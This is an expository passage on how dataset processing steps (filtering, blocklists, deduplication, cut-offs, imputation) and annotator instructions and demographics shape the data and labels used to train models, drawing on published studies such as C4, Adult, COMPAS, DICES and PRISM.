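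By one estimate, training on all 240 trillion tokens in the DataComp-LM pool might become preferable to training on a filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 90 million times the compute of DataComp-LM's largest standard training run, so the estimate is no reason to stop filtering today. But it does mean a filter that suits one user can be too strict for another, who would need the discarded text to correct it.

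Average scores can also hide losses that affect one group. Suppose 5% of a corpus's million documents are in a particular dialect. A filter keeps only 30% of these documents but 60% of the rest, and the makers then apply a second filter with the same keep rates.

| Stage | Dialect documents | Other documents | Dialect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 50,000 | 950,000 | 5.0% |
| After one filter | 15,000 | 570,000 | 2.6% |
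| After two filters | 4,500 | 342,000 | 1.3% |

Each filter keeps 30% of dialect documents and 60% of other documents, which halves the ratio of dialect to other documents. A later user can estimate the dialect's final share by running a dialect classifier on the corpus. But the user can't tell from the remaining documents whether the filters lowered that share or whether the dialect made up 1.3% of the original corpus and the filters kept all documents at the same rate.

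Real filters seem to have this kind of bias. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters on web documents that a classifier had identified as African American English or as the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave the African American English documents lower scores on average, making them more likely to be removed. The study compared scores, so the number of documents removed would depend on where each developer set the threshold.

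### Blocklists

C4's blocklist was a simpler kind of filter. It removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English.

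The list was also a poor way to identify offensive content. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics. In a small sample of removed pages containing the word "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

The dialect figures are uncertain because the classifier was trained on tweets. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to check C4 documents that the classifier had labelled African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of documents with a classifier score between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those with a score above 0.9. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to a mixture of genuine dialect and other text.

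The blocklist also changed which features of the dialect remained. Omitting "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature in the unfiltered version but much rarer in C4. Adding more copies of the surviving documents would not correct this. Neither study trained models with and without the removed text, so its effect on a model's behaviour is a plausible inference.

A user who knew about the list of banned words could search C4 for them and confirm that they were missing. But without the unfiltered version, nobody could have measured whose writing the filter had removed along with them.

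### Duplicates and missing values

After deduplication, a user can check whether any duplicates are left, but can't tell how many copies of a page there once were or whether the maker kept the oldest one. The exact method may matter little for general language models. Li, Fang and colleagues found that two methods gave average scores within 0.2 points of each other. The order of steps can still change the result. Li, Gardner and colleagues deduplicated the pages from each of their three extractors, then combined the sets and deduplicated again, which removed another 7–8% of the tokens.

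Missing values are mostly a problem in tables of measurements. Suppose 100 patients should have a blood-test result but 40 do not, and the dataset's maker fills the gaps with the average of the other 60. A user can easily notice this because 40 patients have exactly the same value. It also reduces the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary, by about 23%. If the maker instead uses a model to fill the gaps with varied, realistic values, the user may not be able to detect it. The user then can't tell which patients had the test, although doctors may have ordered it only for those who worried them. A column marking the filled values would show this and take very little effort to add.

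### Cut-offs

A cut-off turns a number into a category, as with income in the Adult dataset. The data comes from a 1994 United States census survey, and researchers use it to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated the dataset to a public repository in 1996. More than 300 papers on fairness have used it.

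*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that many of the results depend on the $50,000 cut-off. In 1994, $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that predicted "below $50,000" for everyone would thus be right for about 76% of the population and 89% of women. A standard model trained on Adult was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate for women, a difference that largely reflects how few women earned more than $50,000.

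The researchers then varied the cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000, and both accuracy and measured unfairness changed substantially. They also tested methods for making a model give favourable predictions to different groups at equal rates. These methods reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than near $50,000.

Adult's users always knew the cut-off and could count how many women fell below it, but they couldn't try another one because they didn't have the original incomes. To recover them, Ding and colleagues had to identify the undocumented survey and match Adult's columns to more than 400 candidate variables. *FETA* (2022), which presents a method for training fairer models, used the reconstructed data to set the cut-off at $30,000 instead. Civil Comments avoids this problem by giving the share of "toxic" votes, so each user can choose the cut-off.

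Dates can have cut-offs too. Some American courts use COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica collected the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and their later arrests through March 2016. To study what happened within two years, it should have kept only people screened by April 1, 2014. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had applied this limit to people who were not arrested again but not to those who were. The dataset therefore contained 998 extra reoffenders, which raised its two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

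The error changes the estimated chance that a person with a high score will reoffend. It doesn't affect the false positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend but had received a high score, because it added only people who had reoffended. Researchers had used the data for three years before Barenstein plotted the screening dates and saw that, after April 2014, only people who had reoffended remained. If ProPublica had released the table without those dates, the error would not have been visible.

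### Splitting

As the UCR archive showed, a user can find identical examples in the training and test data, but can't identify two recordings of the same subject without a record of the subjects.

For language models, test questions may also appear in the pretraining text. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact copies of the answers to several text-generation tests and found between 1.87% and 24.88% of them. Such copies do not always inflate scores. Li, Fang and colleagues' model scored 51.8 on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and 52.7 after they removed the MMLU matches they could find from the training text. Checking for copies requires the training text, so someone who has downloaded only the finished model has to rely on whatever its developer reports.

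### Descriptions, code and raw data

Dataset makers can record a processing step by describing it in prose, releasing the code and settings, or keeping the data from before the step.

| Record | What a user can find out | What a user can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Prose description | What the makers intended and why | Nothing directly, though the user can add data to compensate |
| Code with settings and versions | What the step did, including details the makers overlooked | Any step, if the original input is still available |
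| Raw data | What the step removed or changed, even if nobody described it | Any removal or cut-off, by processing the data again |

Prose descriptions of processing are the easiest to read, and are what datasheets and Croissant's preprocessing fields can hold. They often omit details that the dataset's makers did not consciously choose. For example, Freeburg traced the format of Books3, a large collection of books used to train language models, to a short script that ran a conversion program with its default settings. The program added symbols for headings and bullet points. "We converted the books to text" would have been an honest description, but it would have left out the added symbols.

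Code can show which filters were applied, but it doesn't explain why someone chose them. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends publishing both the code and the reasons for every filtering step. It also recommends that dataset makers define "high-quality data", since the term has no fixed meaning. The versions of outside programs also matter, because the same script can produce different text if a default setting changes.

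Code can replace the dataset for a while. Google, for example, first released C4 as instructions for building it. Baack and colleagues call a dataset replicable if an outsider could make a substantially similar one from its documented sources and steps, which requires the sources to remain accessible. Freeburg could not repeat the measurement of The Pile, an older corpus, because the available copy no longer included Books3 and four other parts.

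Keeping the raw data is the only method that works for mistakes nobody has thought of. For Adult, that would have meant storing one more column of fewer than 50,000 numbers. For web text, storage is a serious expense. The DataComp-LM pool is 370 terabytes after compression. The final dataset has 1.6% as many tokens, so it would need roughly 6 terabytes at the same rate. Few users could store the whole pool, and because it contains only extracted text, they still couldn't use it to recover a table deleted during extraction.

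Dataset makers often don't need to keep their own copy of the original pages. Li, Gardner and colleagues could repeat the extraction because Common Crawl still had them. Later users can do the same if the dataset keeps each page's address, archive identifier and date. Makers can also attach quality scores to documents instead of deleting the low-scoring ones, as the RedPajama-v2 corpus does. If a step deletes very little, they can save the deletions separately. Freeburg saved the headings and similar lines removed from 27 books and could restore every book exactly.

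The legal obstacles are harder to avoid. Baack and colleagues report that developers commonly cite the threat of copyright lawsuits as a reason for sharing less about their data. They also advise dataset makers to avoid collecting sensitive information, such as phone numbers and health details, and to let people request the removal of their data. A permanent public copy of everything would conflict with both recommendations. For example, it would publish the phone numbers that a filter was meant to remove.

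Makers who can't release the raw data can still publish counts from before and after each processing step, broken down by language, dialect and source. In the dialect example, they would report that 9% of the dialect documents and 36% of the others passed both filters. A user could then look for more text in the dialect, or test the model on the dialect before relying on it. But the makers would have to think of counting the dialect before they deleted the data.

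## How do the instructions given to annotators change the labels?

A dataset normally stores the annotators' answers without the exact question they were asked. Changing the question can change the answers, even if the two versions seem logically equivalent. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Judging facts, judging norms* by asking people about the same rules in two ways.

The study used four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule banned anything that had at least one of three features. Under the pet code, for example, a dog was unsuitable if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. Each of the first three rules had 2,000 photographs to label, and the forum guidelines had 2,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset.

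To produce descriptive labels, some annotators saw only the features and said whether each one was present. An item counted as a violation if the annotator ticked any feature. To produce normative labels, other annotators read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition.

The descriptive labels implied more violations in all four settings, although both methods would give the same result if people applied the rules mechanically. The gap averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 features, annotators who had read the rule were also less likely to say that the feature was present.

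The share of items whose labels differed significantly between the two conditions ranged from 3.5% of comments to 37.8% of meals. A test with a 5% significance threshold can flag 3.5% of items by chance, so the figure for comments is weak evidence about any particular comment. But with only 20 answers per condition, the test also misses many real differences.

Suppose 20 annotators are asked which of three features a dog in a photograph has. Twelve say that it is large, and nobody ticks the other two features. Another 20 annotators read the pet code, and 9 of them say that the dog breaks it. The difference is too small to be significant for one photograph, but it changes the majority label from "violation" to "no violation". If the numbers were 19 and 16, the label would stay the same. The wording of the question therefore matters most for borderline items. Among meals for which at least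 20% of the answers about features disagreed with the rest, 63% had significantly different labels under the two questions.

Publishing the share of votes, as Civil Comments does, only partly solves this problem. A user who knew about a 15-point gap could raise the cut-off for a violation from 50% to 65%. But the gap varies between items and settings, so the user would need some normative labels to choose the new cut-off.

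### Why people are more lenient about rules

The labels may have differed because the rule gave annotators useful context. A skirt may seem short for an office but not for a party. To check this, Balagopalan and colleagues asked a third set of annotators about the features and told them the purpose, such as finding clothes suitable for an office or school. Their descriptive labels still differed from the normative ones in all four settings. For meals and pets, stating the purpose did not significantly change the descriptive labels. For comments, it increased the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%.

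Two other explanations also failed. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, rather than violated it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the reasons before the verdict.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm someone, whereas a wrong description is only inaccurate. They did not test this directly, and it doesn't obviously explain why the gap was larger for meals and dogs than for people's clothes and comments. The features of the meals and dogs may have been more ambiguous.

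### From the labels to the model

The researchers then trained standard image and text models on each set of labels and tested how well they predicted normative labels for new items. Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and falsely flagged more items as violations. On average, using descriptive labels reduced accuracy as much as adding errors to 20–40% of the normative training labels or removing 50–95% of the normative training data. A forum with a small budget might therefore do better to collect normative labels for a few hundred comments than to borrow a much larger dataset with descriptive labels.

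For comments, switching from descriptive to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model. These results varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures are less reliable than those for images.

This comparison favours normative labels by design, because they define the correct answer in the test. That is reasonable for a forum that wants to reproduce people's decisions about its rules. Someone counting large dogs in photographs would want descriptive labels, because a model trained on normative ones would probably count too few. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should decide if a rule was broken by settling the facts first and then applying logic. An organisation that thinks they should might regard the harsher, descriptive labels as correct. All these users need to know whether the annotators were asked to describe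 facts or to judge rule violations.

The size of the gap may differ in other datasets. All the annotators lived in the United States or Canada and came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers also selected items in which at least one feature was arguably present. A more typical collection would contain more clear cases, so the average gap would probably be smaller.

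Few developers disclose how they collected their labels, so it is hard to know how often they use descriptive labels to enforce rules. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that this is standard practice, and give Perspective, Jigsaw's service for scoring toxic comments, as an example.

### Personal opinions and shared standards

Instructions also differ in how much room they leave for annotators' opinions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that dataset makers should either invite annotators' own views or prescribe one standard for everyone. Inviting annotators' views suits a researcher who studies how beliefs about hate speech vary, or a company that wants to estimate how many users would accept a moderation decision. Prescribing one standard suits a platform that wants a model to enforce its content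 policy, even where some annotators disagree with it. If the makers do neither, the labels mix opinion and policy in unknown proportions.

To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and asked them to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance.

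| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Asked whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Asked the same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Agreement was 73.9%, but chance alone would have produced about 67% because one answer was much more common than the other. The short definition did no better than asking for personal feelings, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. A dataset whose documentation says only that annotators "used a definition of hate speech" might therefore contain mostly personal opinions. The detailed guidelines made people apply the same standard, though high agreement doesn't show that the standard was a good one.

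The instructions also affect what disagreement means. If annotators gave their own views, a 12–8 split may be useful information about people, which a majority vote would discard. If they were applying one standard, the same split means some of them made mistakes or the guidelines did not cover the case. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) offers a way to tell whether disagreement comes from vague criteria or from items that really fit several categories. Dataset makers can then decide whether to tighten the definitions or keep several labels.

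Röttger and colleagues call annotation that invites personal views "descriptive", which is easy to confuse with the descriptive labels above. All three of their groups said whether a post was hateful, and none judged whether its author had broken a platform's rule. By Balagopalan and colleagues' definition, all three groups therefore produced descriptive labels. A user needs to know both whose standard the annotators applied and whether they were judging a feature or a violation, as these invented questions show:

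| | Annotator's own view | Prescribed standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature** | Do you find this comment insulting? | Is this comment insulting under the attached definition? |
| **Violation** | Do you think this comment breaks our ban on insults? | Does this comment break our ban on insults, as the attached guidelines explain it? |

Neither experiment tested whether detailed guidelines would close the gap between descriptive and normative labels. Such guidelines might narrow it, because the gap is widest for ambiguous items and good guidelines make fewer items ambiguous.

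### The layout of the task

The arrangement of questions on the screen can change the labels even when the definitions stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Annotators who saw both options on one screen labelled 26.8% of the tweets as hate speech, compared with 33.5% for those who went through all their tweets looking for hate speech and then again for offensive language.

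Models trained on the five sets of labels made different predictions. But a model did no better on test labels from the layout it was trained on than on labels from the others, so there is little evidence that knowing the layout would change which dataset a user chooses. A screenshot of the layout is still worth including because it takes almost no effort. Layout may also matter when models do the labelling. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) tested seven language models on the same tweets and found them reliable but sensitive to design.

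### Longer text and example pictures

Opinions matter less in the labelling of surgical images, where annotators find an object and trace its outline. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, compared three sets of instructions for outlining instruments in videos of keyhole surgery. They had each of 234 video frames annotated 60 times. The annotators were 156 employees of four annotation companies and 708 crowdworkers from MTurk, and each person saw only one set of instructions.

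The main measure was the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the outlines do not overlap. The researchers called a score of 0 a severe error. An annotator who missed an instrument completely would get this score.

| Instructions | Length | Median change in severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Short text on common cases | 168 words | Baseline |
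| Longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases | 446 words | 0.4% more than with the short text |
| Longer text with pictures | 961 words | 33.9% fewer than with the longer text alone |

The longer text made no significant difference, although professional annotators had said in a survey that detailed descriptions would help. The pictures reduced severe errors at all four companies and on MTurk, mainly in difficult images. Compared with the short text, they multiplied the odds of a severe error by 0.37, which would reduce an error rate of 50% to about 27%. The pictures made no significant difference to the accuracy of an outline once the annotator had found the instrument.

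The experiment did not fully isolate the effect of pictures, because the instructions with pictures also had 515 more words than the longer text-only version and covered rare cases in more depth. But adding 278 words earlier had not helped, so the pictures are the more likely cause of the improvement. The study also used only one collection of images and trained no models on the labels. The researchers were mainly interested in test data, where a wrong outline can lower the score of a model that was right.

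The companies' annotators did much better than the crowdworkers. With the short text, the median number of severe errors was 307 for the companies and 549 for MTurk, and the median Dice scores were 0.93 and 0.67. After accounting for the instructions and the type of image, a professional's odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times a crowdworker's. Pictures in the instructions reduced severe errors by a median of 34.4% at the companies but by only 13.6% on MTurk, so good instructions did not make up for the difference between the two workforces. Practice may explain some of the difference, since each professional annotated 72 images and each crowdworker only four. The two groups also used different software. Annotators' personal backgrounds can affect labels too, particularly in matters of opinion.

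*Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, tested whether annotation companies could get the same benefit by checking their work. Having an experienced colleague review and correct every image left the median Dice score unchanged at two of the four companies and raised it by less than 2% at the others. Better instructions helped much more. The follow-up used the same image collection, the same three sets of instructions and apparently the same 708 crowdworkers as the original study, so it is not an independent replication.

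Examples in the instructions can change how much annotators mark without making them more consistent. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, asked crowdworkers to mark the words that showed whether a film review was positive or negative. Crowdworkers marked 45% of the words when the examples had long highlighted phrases and 36% when they had short ones, but neither set of examples increased agreement. Agreement was highest when a precise definition told them to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident about the reviewer's opinion. The definition had no such advantage in a second dataset, which consisted of common-sense questions.

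Pictures of surgical instruments in the instructions help annotators notice instruments that are definitely there, but examples of "important" words teach them a convention, which would have been different with other examples. Someone who uses the labels without seeing the examples could easily mistake that convention for a fact about how people read.

Annotators' instructions can affect which explanation method a developer chooses. Chiang and Lee graded five methods for explaining a model's output by checking whether each picked out the same words that annotators had marked. Integrated Gradients ranked first when annotators had received the precise definition, but third when they had been told to extract the parts "critical for predicting" the sentiment.

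### What a short summary loses

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested how less detailed instructions affect labels. They asked 307 people to decide whether the entrances in 100 photographs were "barrier-free" for wheelchair users. The full rules banned steps, allowed a doorstep of up to 2 centimetres and required ramps to have a handrail. A shortened version allowed a "small" doorstep if it was technically necessary and said that ramps must be safe and easy to use. The vaguest version said only that wheelchair users must be able to enter without help.

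Annotators gave the correct answer 85.6% of the time with the full rules, 76.8% with the shortened rules, and 74.9% with the vague standard, so most of the benefit came from the details the shortened version left out. Offering a bonus for accuracy added only about 2 points.

"Correct" here means the answer matched the full rules, which one of the researchers had used to label the photographs. Someone who accepted a ramp without a handrail was applying a different standard and was not necessarily wrong about wheelchairs. If the documentation records only that annotators "marked entrances as barrier-free", a later user of the labels can't tell whether a ramp without a handrail counts. A route-planning app that uses the labels could then send someone to an entrance they can't use.

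The full rules helped even though they were fewer than 100 words long, whereas Rädsch and colleagues' 278 extra words did not. Length is therefore a poor guide to whether instructions are adequate. It matters more whether they tell annotators how to label the cases they would otherwise disagree on.

The experiments support recording five parts of the instructions:

| Part | A mistake that a user could make without it |
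|---|---|
| Question wording | Treating "this dog is large" as "this dog breaks the pet code" |
| Definitions | Assuming that "barrier-free" rules out even a 1-centimetre doorstep |
| Examples | Mistaking a pattern that the examples taught for the annotators' own judgment |
| Rules for doubtful cases | Assuming that ramps without handrails count as accessible |
| Stated purpose | Assuming that annotators of forum comments knew the labels were for judging respectfulness |

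The evidence that instructions change labels is strongest for question wording and rules on doubtful cases. It is weaker for stated purpose, which had no significant effect in two of Balagopalan and colleagues' four settings. Purpose may also matter for model annotators, since *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models consider a rule's purpose as well as its text when they judge violations.

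The easiest way to record all five is to publish the document that annotators received, with screenshots of the task. Even Rädsch and colleagues' longest instructions filled only 16 slides. They also examined competitions registered in 2020 and 2021 with MICCAI, the main international society for medical image computing. They found no reported labelling instructions for 76% of the eligible tasks, although these are explicitly requested in the society's reporting guideline. Instructions are often missing in language processing too. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025, and found released guidelines for only 34.1%.

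Users can't fully reconstruct missing instructions from the labels. *Thinking Like an Annotator* (2023) presents a method that searches a finished image dataset for typical examples of each category and pairs them with text. The method could show a user what most entrances labeled "barrier-free" look like, but typical examples reveal little about how annotators were told to handle doubtful cases. They also can't show whether annotators were describing a photograph or judging whether it showed a violation.

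Some dataset makers have good reasons not to publish their full annotation instructions. Rädsch and colleagues excluded 20 competition tasks from their count, including one whose instructions would have revealed where the anomalies were in the test images. Organisers could avoid this problem by releasing the instructions after the competition ends. A company with a confidential content policy could at least publish the question it asked annotators and say whether they were judging features or violations. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend a similar minimum for models trained on descriptive labels, with a warning that these models may do badly at judging rule violations.

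Dataset makers should also record which version of the instructions each label follows. Röttger and colleagues advise makers who want annotators to apply a single standard to treat disagreement as a reason to clarify the instructions, which may take several rounds. Unless someone redoes the early labels, they will follow different rules from the later ones, and the final instructions will describe how only part of the dataset was labeled.

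## Does it matter who the annotators were?

Annotators who read the same instructions can still give different labels. One may have worked for years as a content moderator, while another belongs to the group that a comment insults or is hurrying because the platform pays by the task. Documentation tends to call all of this "annotator information", but the term covers four kinds of record:

- demographic background, such as age, gender and ethnicity
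- expertise, such as medical training
- working conditions, meaning the pay, the platform and the employer
- the number of annotators per item, with an identifier showing which labels came from the same person

Researchers have mostly studied demographic background, and their results conflict.

### Differences between groups

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans on MTurk to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. The annotators then answered questions about their identity and beliefs.

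Black annotators rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. Annotators' beliefs mattered much more than their race. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found these posts, with a correlation of −0.51. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in the ratings that a factor explains, which is about 26% for racist beliefs, about 14% for political leaning and about 1% for race. The figure for race is low partly because just 13% of the annotators were Black.

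The belief questions came after the ratings, so rating the posts may have influenced the answers. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six annotators per post. For prejudiced posts, only beliefs about race and offensive speech were significantly or nearly significantly associated with the ratings. Sap and colleagues also found that, for prejudiced posts, toxicity scores from Jigsaw's Perspective service better matched the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs. This suggests that a model can reproduce one group's judgments more closely than another's, though it doesn't show who labelled Perspective's training data.

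Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited annotators who matched the United States population in sex, age and race. For one part of their POPQUORN dataset, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated comments about 0.29 points higher than white annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

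The comments already had offensiveness scores from an earlier project. These scores correlated at 0.66 with white annotators' average ratings but only at about 0.4 with those of Black or Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens infer that the earlier annotators were probably white. But a sample that matches the population contains many more white people, which makes their averages less noisy and would by itself raise the correlation.

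In most datasets, different annotators see different items, so a group can look strict just because it received worse items. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *DICES Dataset* by having 104 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. Some groups agreed among themselves more than others, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, and white raters by the share who chose the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics influence safety ratings more than others.

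### One person or fifty ratings?

Pei and Jurgens' analysis accounted for differences between comments but not between individual annotators. Each person rated about 50 comments. If one Black annotator is unusually strict, the analysis treats that person's 50 high ratings as if they came from 50 different Black annotators.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed the same ratings with a separate baseline for each annotator. No demographic characteristic then had a clear effect by itself. This makes the 0.29-point gap less certain than it first appeared, but it doesn't prove that the groups were alike, because the method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero.

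Some combinations of annotator and text still had an effect. Hateful words raised ratings more among older annotators than among younger ones. In a second dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while the pattern was reversed among liberals. Averaging over everyone of the same age would hide both differences.

Maurer and colleagues also randomly split the annotators of a third dataset into two halves with similar demographics. Only about half the effects appeared in both groups. A dataset maker who recruited new annotators with the same demographic profile should therefore not expect quite the same labels.

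How much groups of annotators differ in their labels can depend on the source of the text and on the instructions. *P1SCO* (2026) reports that men and women labelled social media posts differently, with larger differences on Reddit and YouTube than on Instagram. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (2022), people from four demographic backgrounds labelled arguments in the same documents under four sets of guidelines, and the gap between groups varied widely with the guidelines. A table of annotators' ages and ethnicities is therefore hard to interpret without the instructions they followed.

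### Studies that find little effect

Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, compared men's and women's labels on four language tasks, including rating the emotion in headlines and the similarity of words. The only significant difference they found was that men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often when judging sentiment.

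Male and female annotators both tended to agree more with the combined answer of all the other annotators than with the combined answer of their own gender. Biester and colleagues suggest that the number of annotators matters more here than their gender, because combining more answers reduces noise. Their study is weak evidence about toxicity because the tasks had little to do with identity and only three men and three women annotated the headlines.

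In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict how each of 5,002 annotators would label a comment's toxicity. The basic model had a separate output layer for each annotator. A second model added layers for demographic groups, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, and a third had the same extra layers but assigned people to groups at random.

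Including the annotators' demographic groups did not significantly improve accuracy. For female annotators, the three models scored 62.23, 62.25 and 62.41 out of 100. The differences for male annotators were also negligible.

Each annotator gave about 22 labels, and these models saw most of them in training. A person's past labels may already provide the information that their demographic group would have added. Orlikowski and colleagues note that an earlier team improved its predictions on the same dataset by adding demographic information, but that team compared its results with those of a model that predicted only the combined label. The experiment therefore shows that demographics add little once a model has individual labels, but not whether they help when it has none.

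### How both results can be right

Suppose that 10% of annotators belong to a group that a comment mocks. Of these, 80% call the comment toxic, compared with 40% of everyone else. The overall share is:

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.44

The majority label is therefore "not toxic", which contradicts four out of five members of the group.

Yet group membership explains only about 6% of the disagreement. If "toxic" counts as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, the total variance is 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.2464, and the difference between the groups accounts for 0.10 × 0.90 × (0.80 − 0.40)² = 0.0144 of it.

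Demographics don't help much with prediction either. Guessing "not toxic" for every annotator is right 56% of the time. Guessing "toxic" for members of the group the comment mocks and "not toxic" for everyone else raises this to 62%. Demographics explain 6% of the variance, but the dataset's label still differs from the judgment of most annotators in that group.

The percentage of variance explained is low because the group is small, so it is a poor guide to whether a demographic field matters to a user who wants to protect that group. A better measure for that user is how often the group's majority differs from the overall majority, particularly on comments about the group. For example, Goyal and colleagues found that LGBTQ annotators tended to rate content attacking their own group as more toxic than other annotators did. There is much less reason to expect a difference on labels that have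 nothing to do with identity.

### Feedback on language models

Developers also use annotators to shape how chatbots answer. The annotators rate or compare a model's responses, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Their preferences are the labels, and there is often no correct answer to check them against.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate their responses. The ranking of the models varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven places among those from Africa. Some of these changes may not reflect regional tastes, because random samples of 100 people also produced noisy rankings and participants chose their own topics.

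Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting small groups choose one model for everybody. In the United States, models chosen by 100 men tended to suit the population less well than models chosen by 100 people from a representative sample. When 100 white people chose, the population was slightly better off on average than with a representative sample, but people who were not white were worse off, like the minority in the 10% example.

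When American participants compared the most popular model with three others, it won only about 45% of the time. So even a representative sample can produce a choice that most people would not have made.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compared 28 models using 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

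These numbers probably make the differences in taste look larger than they are. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in preferences could move one of them several places. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits study participants and benefits if developers want demographically balanced samples. Still, the study is large, and age is easy to record in broad bands.

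Both teams showed that people differ in which existing models they prefer, so a model trained on young people's preferences would likely suit older people less well. This is not proven, because neither team trained separate models on different groups' feedback.

### Expertise

Every conversation in the smaller DICES set also has a safety label from one of the company's trust and safety experts, which five other experts checked. This label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30% of all conversations (about 105), the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, and in 4% (about 14) the reverse happened.

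A developer who trained a safety filter on the crowd's majority labels would therefore teach it to allow many conversations that the experts would block. The experts' labels probably follow company policy more closely, because the experts write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. The crowd's labels are probably closer to ordinary users' opinions, so they aren't wrong just because they differ from the experts'.

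Documentation should state what expert annotators knew and what their job was, because the word "expert" alone is not much help. The experts who labelled the hate-speech tweets in Bender and Friedman's example understood intersectional feminism, which is different from knowing a platform's rules. Expertise is less ambiguous when the task has a correct answer, as with the surgical images, where professional annotators made far fewer severe errors than crowdworkers.

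### Keeping each annotator's labels

Aroyo and colleagues report that most annotation tasks use only three to five people per item. If a dataset maker picks five annotators at random for the comment that 44% of people call toxic, a majority of the five will call it toxic about 39% of the time, just by chance. With 101 annotators, that falls to about 11%. A label from five people and a label from 101 look identical in a finished dataset unless the maker records how many people labeled the item.

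Small panels also often leave out minorities. If 10% of annotators belong to a group, about 59% of randomly chosen five-person panels will contain nobody from it (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A dataset can therefore have a representative pool of annotators and still have no label from that group on most of its items.

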